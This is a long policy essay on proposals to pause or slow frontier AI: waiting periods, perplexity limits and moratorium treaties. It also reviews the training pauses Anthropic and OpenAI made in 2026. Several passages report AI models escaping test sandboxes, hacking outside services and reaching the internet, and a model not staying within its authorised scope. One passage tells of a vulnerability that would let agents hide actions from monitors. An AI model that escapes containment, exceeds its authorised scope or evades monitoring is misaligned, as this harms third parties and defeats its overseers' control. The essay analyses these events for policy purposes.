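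The Straits Times reports that METR, which is assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices, found the company's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. By a rough calculation, even if Anthropic worked without any AI for 60 days, it would lose only about 30 days of progress, and it may keep using every model except the newest. The loss would grow if later models sped up research much more than today's do.

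Several other things could shrink the delay. If a company already spends two weeks testing a model before its researchers use it, a 14-day wait adds nothing. Staff can plan experiments during the wait and run them all on the first day after it ends. The company can also make fewer, larger jumps between models so that it waits less often, but this would make the rule counterproductive, because testers would face a bigger change each time. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, and fewer generations would mean a shorter total delay. The delay could exceed the upper limits only if there were more generations or the agency extended the waits.

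Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing, in September, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Six 90-day waits would add up to a year and a half in theory, but almost certainly not in practice. If Amodei's estimate of the time needed is right, the waiting period can only supplement a stronger measure unless the agency lengthens it considerably.

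### Too little delay, or too much power

Häggström considers the proposal hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, he revised that to 85 km/h. He writes that three more months of life would normally delight him, but that Amodei could instead stop building the technology altogether. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the 60 to 90 days only if its competitors do, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

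Häggström's calculation of 84 days leaves out the chance that testers find a problem during the wait and prevent the disaster, but two weeks gives them little time to do so. annawang notes that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model pursues a task for a long time. If testers do find something on day 13, Anthropic's rule alone does not stop the company from using the model on day 15. So Häggström is right that 14 days adds very little safety, even if disaster is much less likely than he thinks. The main use of the wait may be to show whether a company can carry out such a rule at all.

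Other critics think Amodei asks for too much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the plan's single point of failure. Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

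Some people who favour some preparation for a slowdown have similar worries. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they were unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweighed the danger of bad regulation. They want policymakers to avoid creating an apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

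A fixed wait is less vulnerable to this than most alternatives, because officials who can only start a 60-day clock have few favours to sell and little to threaten companies with. The danger is that an agency could extend the wait for one company's model and not for its rival's, particularly as Amodei would let it extend waits "substantially". Congress could limit this by capping each extension, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and requiring new evidence for a second extension. Parekh says Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up far behind would be exempt until it caught up, but by then the established companies might have helped to decide what counts as "significantly greater".

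### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a stop that would end once a condition was met. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going further. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants to test *monitorability*, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

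OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* as a yardstick, alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Testers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability p it assigned to each actual next token, and average −log p. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

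*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives perplexity scores for the company's own models. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. He argues that ordinary benchmarks stop being informative once models master them, whereas perplexity has remained useful for years and works the same way whether people or AI did the research. Perplexity also has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs.

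He proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is a clearer exit rule than the 2023 letter had. But if researchers never found a successor, the limit would either become a moratorium or, more likely, come under heavy pressure from companies that wanted to continue.

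Pachocki admits four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, notably step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its score. Text is never perfectly predictable and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a tiny improvement near that minimum could mean a large gain in intelligence.

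The third weakness is the most serious for a limit. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously through reasoning and other later training. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The limit would therefore depend heavily on the "other evaluations", which OpenAI has not specified.

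Comparing companies' scores is also difficult in practice. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Microsoft's AI chief says that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An auditor could address this by testing every company's model on the same secret collection of text and correcting for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Companies would have to give the auditor access to the unreleased pretrained model, because later training changes how well it predicts ordinary text.

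OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. It also has not said who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that did not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). The number will be hard to choose because, by Pachocki's account, nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.75 would have stopped OpenAI soon after its breakthroughs in mathematics, while 0.68 would let developers pass through the whole range in which he expects the next surprises.

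## What happened when AI companies paused their own work?

Anthropic promised to pause under stated conditions well before anything made it do so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls the policy the first of its kind, and other leading developers followed with their own. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

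### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic loosened the policy before it removed the pledge. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it had a model at ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections, because evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons. By then Anthropic had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the 2023 policy required. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

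That revision had replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that within a week SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, moving it from "moderate" to "weak". SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, in October 2025.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding. A weaker duty remains in an appendix, quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*. Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead over competitors.

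The old rule required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards caught up. The last condition of the new rule limits any pause to the length of a company's lead over its rivals. A company two months ahead would have to stop for two months at most, and a company level with its rivals would not have to stop at all, however dangerous its model was.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused alone, the others would carry on. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a June 2026 report by two Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that Anthropic would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. The blog post argues that Anthropic will never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse to pause.

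Anthropic's reason is a good argument against stopping alone for a year, but a much weaker one against stopping for a few weeks, when a leading company would lose only part of its lead. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that keeping the promise put more money at stake over time, since Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the promise, most recently in the month when investors valued it at $380 billion. This is weak evidence of motive, because the valuation rose so steadily that almost any change would have fitted the pattern.

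Amodei has since made a vaguer promise than the 2023 pledge, which made the decision to stop depend on tests. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. The commentator Zvi (thezvi) objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice this change and then stop.

OpenAI's rule is narrower but still in force. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well, so OpenAI may have to stop work on such a model even if it has no immediate plans to release it.

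### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other services. By the end of the month, Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, its staff attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses, tightened the isolation of training systems and expanded monitoring. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

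OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and the hacking was only part of the reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. This makes the hold the clearest case in 2026 of a company stopping work in line with a rule it had already published. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release.

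OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and collect "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead with the run, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI had earlier called the run "planned", so it is unclear whether the company interrupted the run or postponed its start. Interrupting it would have been the stronger step, since the company would already have been spending money on it.

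In September, less than a month after the restart, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

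OpenAI's 11-day pause is good evidence that a short stop can be productive. In that time the company learned of several specific ways out of its systems and closed them. It could have run the same tests without stopping, but then it would have been training its most capable models while those ways out were still open.

The September incident also suggests that OpenAI ended its August pause too early. During that pause, OpenAI worked on isolation and network controls, then judged them good enough to restart its largest run. The agents then found routes that the August work had missed. OpenAI says it contained the incident, so the mistake did little harm, but it was a wrongful approval by the company with the most to gain from restarting.

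The public learned of the October restart on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

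### Anthropic's halt and its delayed run

Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its models had reached real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts tasks (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).

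Suspending evaluations removes the danger that the tests themselves create. Unusually for a pause, it also limits what the company can learn about how well its newest models can hack, so it makes sense only if the company also delays releasing them.

The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is different because no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the company delayed the run because it had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Before adopting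 a significant new training method, it now assesses whether the method is safe and whether people can monitor the result.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2 percent of its staff. They matter more if they come from the small group who train frontier models. Amodei's other figure, more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed, is harder to interpret without knowing how many were serious. He describes the number as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

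Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that the delay will last beyond January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose at most half its lead by stopping for six weeks.

### Releases held back

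Both companies have also finished models but kept them from the public. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. On the day in April when Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for general release, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems to reach it. Keeping a model from the public protects people only if the company also controls who can still use it.

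In November, Anthropic said it had postponed the launch of some newer models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring. Unlike a delayed launch, this also limits how the company's own staff use the model.

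OpenAI's most prominent case is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Outsiders have difficulty tracking a shelved version because the company can release a later one under a new number. Within weeks, Zvi was looking ahead to a version 6.2.

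### How the pauses compare

The table covers the stops to training and testing. In each case the company itself decided to stop and judged when to resume.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hacking of Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's own account |
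| OpenAI's largest run | The same incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until 28 August, about a month | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Escape tests by AI agents | 11 days | Repair of the weaknesses found | A review by METR and Redwood, who had not verified the repairs |
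| Anthropic, summer | Models reached outside systems during tests | Some cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Not reported | Anthropic's statement, and later its share prospectus |
| Anthropic's next model | None: a precaution | The start of pretraining | Smaller-scale research, product releases | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security work | The prospectus confirms a delay but not the dates |

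In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The 2026 pauses count against the strongest version of that argument, because two fierce competitors each stopped valuable work without waiting for the other to agree. Anthropic made both of its training pauses after dropping the 2023 pledge, so a company can pause without a written promise to do so.

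Most of the pauses followed a break-in or an escape, when the company faced angry victims and had an obvious fault to repair. Almost any business would pause under those conditions, so we can learn little from these cases about how a company would respond to ambiguous evidence, such as a model that seems to be hiding its intentions but has harmed nobody. Only the hold on OpenAI's largest run and Anthropic's pretraining delay come close to that situation, and neither company has said what result would have kept it from ever restarting.

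The pauses were also short compared with what a serious problem might require. A network fault can be repaired in 11 days, but nobody knows how long it would take to correct a fault in a model's goals, and the company would lose ground to its rivals throughout.

### Can anyone check the six-week delay?

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's pretraining delay deserves the attention it received. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay before Amodei presented it to the public as caution.

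On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its S-1, the disclosure document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the company had delayed the start of its next big pretraining run by over a month to make the weights harder to steal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) and NDTV's report, both drawing on Reuters, begin by reporting that Anthropic "paused" training, but the passage they describe concerns a run that had not begun.

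Amodei's essay is consistent with the filing, but he also gave the months, added alignment to the reasons, and warned that the delay might grow. Both probably describe the same run, although this is an inference from how closely they match.

Earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal action, which is why Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the filing can't show that the run would otherwise have been ready in November, since training runs can also slip when chips or data arrive late. It also can't show that the extra weeks made the model safer.

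According to the filing, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, so releasing a model late would probably be expensive. The company also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*). *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

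Companies don't necessarily expect the risks they disclose to happen, though. Risk factors fill nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, but Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many. Anthropic's existing products were also unaffected. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

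Tech Trenches also infers that investors saw no cost in the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay. The blog concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which could explain some of the rise. The inference is weaker still because, as the blog itself points out, investors had been able to read about the delay since October, before the shares were listed. The price should therefore already have reflected most of the cost.

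The prospectus is a better guide to how far Anthropic would go alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from a close reading that the company will accept outside evaluators by itself but expects any wider slowdown to involve the whole industry. He also reads its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, investors should not expect a six-week delay to become a six-month one unless competitors slow down too.

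Anthropic could fix much of what Tech Trenches complains about without a new law by giving an outside evaluator its original schedule, the list of requirements it wants to meet, and the computing records that would show when pretraining begins. The list matters most, and the evaluator would need it before January. Otherwise, when the run starts, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether Anthropic met its standard or lowered it.

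## How would an open-ended moratorium work, and how would it end?

Anthropic's next big training run will start in January unless the company decides that it isn't ready, but under a moratorium no run could start until somebody allowed it. Suppose one country pauses large training runs for ten years, while its neighbour imposes a moratorium that lasts until its parliament lifts it. For ten years, developers in both countries face the same rule. If both parliaments are then deadlocked, training resumes in the first country because supporters of the pause can't win a vote to extend it, and stays illegal in the second because opponents of the moratorium can't win a vote to end it.

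Deadlock is likely because experts will disagree about the dangers of a system that nobody has built. The rule for ending a moratorium therefore matters more than the rule for ending a six-week delay, but supporters of a moratorium have worked out what to ban in much more detail than how to lift the ban.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the early signatories, along with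 Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

Stuart Russell, who also signed the Statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That better describes a licensing system, which lets a developer go ahead once it proves its own system safe. The Statement would make that developer wait until scientists in general and the public agreed too.

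The Statement doesn't appoint anyone to judge either condition. A survey of researchers, a vote of national academies and a panel of government experts are all plausible ways to measure scientific consensus, and they might give different results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A company could point out that most respondents gave a lower figure, though a respondent who sees a 9 percent chance of such an outcome hasn't agreed that the technology is safe.

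The Statement's wording also makes its condition hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, which is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. They could all accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that every developer would use it.

Public support is easier to measure, but it is no easier to decide when there is enough of it. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the Statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. That suggests developers lack public support today, but it doesn't establish what result would show they had gained it. The threshold might be a bare majority in the United States, or a majority in every country. If a parliament's vote to lift the ban counted as proof of public support,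 the condition would add nothing to ordinary lawmaking.

These gaps matter more in a law than in a petition, and politicians have begun drafting laws. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence at home and make the UK seek a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. In February, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already called for British leadership (*Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

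Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Taken literally, this would count against a moratorium too, because if extra time never made superintelligence safer, nobody could meet a safety condition for lifting the ban. His argument is more persuasive if he means that a few months are too short and researchers may need decades.

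### What the draft agreement would ban

ControlAI's draft bill would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone. But a regulator can't test a model for superintelligence until the model exists, and by then it may be too late. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The agreement they propose defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its rules for developers concern the amount of computation used in training.

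| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

When Scher and colleagues proposed the top limit, it was already below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement. The limit would therefore allow new models less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

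People could keep using existing models, including those with published weights. A separate, lower cap on further training is meant to stop developers from making these models much more capable.

The agreement also covers chips, because a limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows who has the hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a secret developer with one small cluster would need a long time to complete a banned training run. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist would also be unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident.

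A company that wanted to train a model between the two limits would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree in writing. The agreement encourages specialised work in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations could even allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

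The most intrusive part is a ban on some research. If better methods kept reducing the computation needed by about two-thirds a year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and the limit would have lost most of its effect. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. For the most dangerous topics, even teaching and publishing would be illegal. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also be hard to confine to general-purpose AI, since a more efficient way to train a medical model may well work for any model.

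The agreement mainly controls training because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That assumption holds up poorly now, because AI has since begun to speed up AI research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic. If governments adopted the agreement now and left such models running, inspectors would also have to check what people used them for. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would be more invasive, and that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

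### Who could tighten, loosen or end it

MIRI's agreement has the same training limits as an earlier, related treaty draft but very different voting rules. The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Under *Article III*, the council would seek consensus on technical changes for 24 hours and then take a majority vote, with one vote per state and no vetoes.

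The November 2025 agreement replaces this council with an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, and either can veto decisions by the technical body below them. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same rule.

| Decision | Book's draft | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit | The agency's director-general alone, for 30 days | The technical body's director-general alone, for 30 days |
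| Keeping that change | Council majority | The United States and China |
| Allowing a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Exempting a type of training | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either government objects |
| Raising the limits | Council majority | The technical body, unless either government objects |
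| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Council majority | The United States and China |
| Changing the main text | Every member state | The United States and China |

If new evidence showed that a run of 10²³ FLOP could produce a dangerous model, the director-general could lower the limit that day under either version of Article III. Under the book's draft, a council majority could then keep the new limit. Only ten members need to attend, so as few as six states could do this. Under MIRI's agreement, the limit would go back up after 30 days if either the United States or China objected. Neither version specifies whether the director-general could issue the same order again.

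If some research continues despite the ban and methods keep improving, a fixed limit will allow more capable models every year. A government with a veto on tightening could therefore weaken the moratorium by blocking every reduction in the limit, without ever proposing to loosen it.

Unanimity helps when the decision is whether to loosen limits. MIRI's agreement needs the consent of both governments to raise a limit, and Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure. Under the book's draft, a majority of states could raise the limits over American and Chinese objections. The United States and China would have little reason to sign a treaty that could release their rivals against their will, which is probably the best argument for the change to unanimity. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement adapts faster when fewer governments have to approve each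 change. That advantage would shrink as the Executive Council grew if each new member also got a veto, since any member of a five-government council could then block any step.

The two versions differ most over ending the ban. *Article XIV* of the book's draft requires every member state to accept a change to the main text, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the council has recommended the change. One small state could therefore keep the treaty in force. But a council majority could still raise the training limit, say from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP, if the agency proposed it. That would leave superintelligence illegal but remove the rule that prevented it. States would surely argue about whether such a change was technical or fundamental. Under MIRI's agreement, the American and Chinese governments could end the moratorium for the whole world without any other member's consent.

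Unanimity also means that either government could veto a short-notice inspection of its own territory. The agreement relies on both countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

### What would count as success?

MIRI's agreement has no end date, and none of its fifteen articles sets conditions for lifting it. The accompanying discussion gives examples of conditions, but they would not bind the two governments. They include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build advanced AI.

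An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), does include a test for lifting its moratorium. It also proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and use superintelligence safely. But the same agency would do the research on controlling powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. The agency also wouldn't exist when the treaty began, because the members promise only to negotiate its creation. The cap would have been harsher than MIRI's because, as written, it bans possessing or using systems above the limit, which would have taken GPT-4 out of service.

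Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts instead with how an agreement would end. Finke distinguishes a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement, from a *relaxation condition*, which only raises the limit and may do so many times. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer and found none that named a specific achievement that would end it, though most set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

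Finke grades seven conditions for ending or relaxing an AI agreement on four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves governments and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
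|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

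Finke ranks accuracy first, and only progress in preparedness scores highly on it. What counts as progress depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments mainly fear AI that escapes human control, they could require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings, or one with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Neither is yet possible for a frontier model. If they fear mass unemployment, they could require each member to submit a plan for coping with it, although a government can submit a plan without being prepared.

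For an agreement aimed at misuse, the exit test could be whether defences withstand attack by skilled testers. Finke describes a defence that such testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without anyone getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten within five days. An exit rule based only on the original test could have led to a wrongful approval.

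If the aim is to stop companies and countries from racing, a single global project would be a more natural end point. Members could then limit that project directly and keep everyone else under the existing rules. But any state whose participation was required could keep the moratorium in place by staying out. A period without AI incidents would be an easier condition to check, but it would provide little evidence of what stronger models would do, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could deliberately cause an incident.

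Finke recommends deferring the preparedness test because nobody can write a good one today. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This is a sensible use of the time, but it turns the moratorium back into a long pause, because the limits lapse if the members agree on nothing. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the fifth year to end. Finke recognises that companies would prepare for a known expiry date, but doesn't deal with governments that have a reason to block agreement. If the limits stayed in force until members agreed, these governments would no longer gain by blocking agreement,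 but governments that wanted a permanent ban would.

### Permanent, or too easy to leave?

Opponents of a moratorium can reasonably fear that it would never end. Under MIRI's agreement, either the United States or China could veto lifting the moratorium because it doubted the evidence, benefited from the freeze, or wanted a concession on trade or Taiwan in return for its vote. If the remaining risk from AI was small, a veto could impose on everyone the kind of long delay that Carlsmith thinks adds more danger than it removes.

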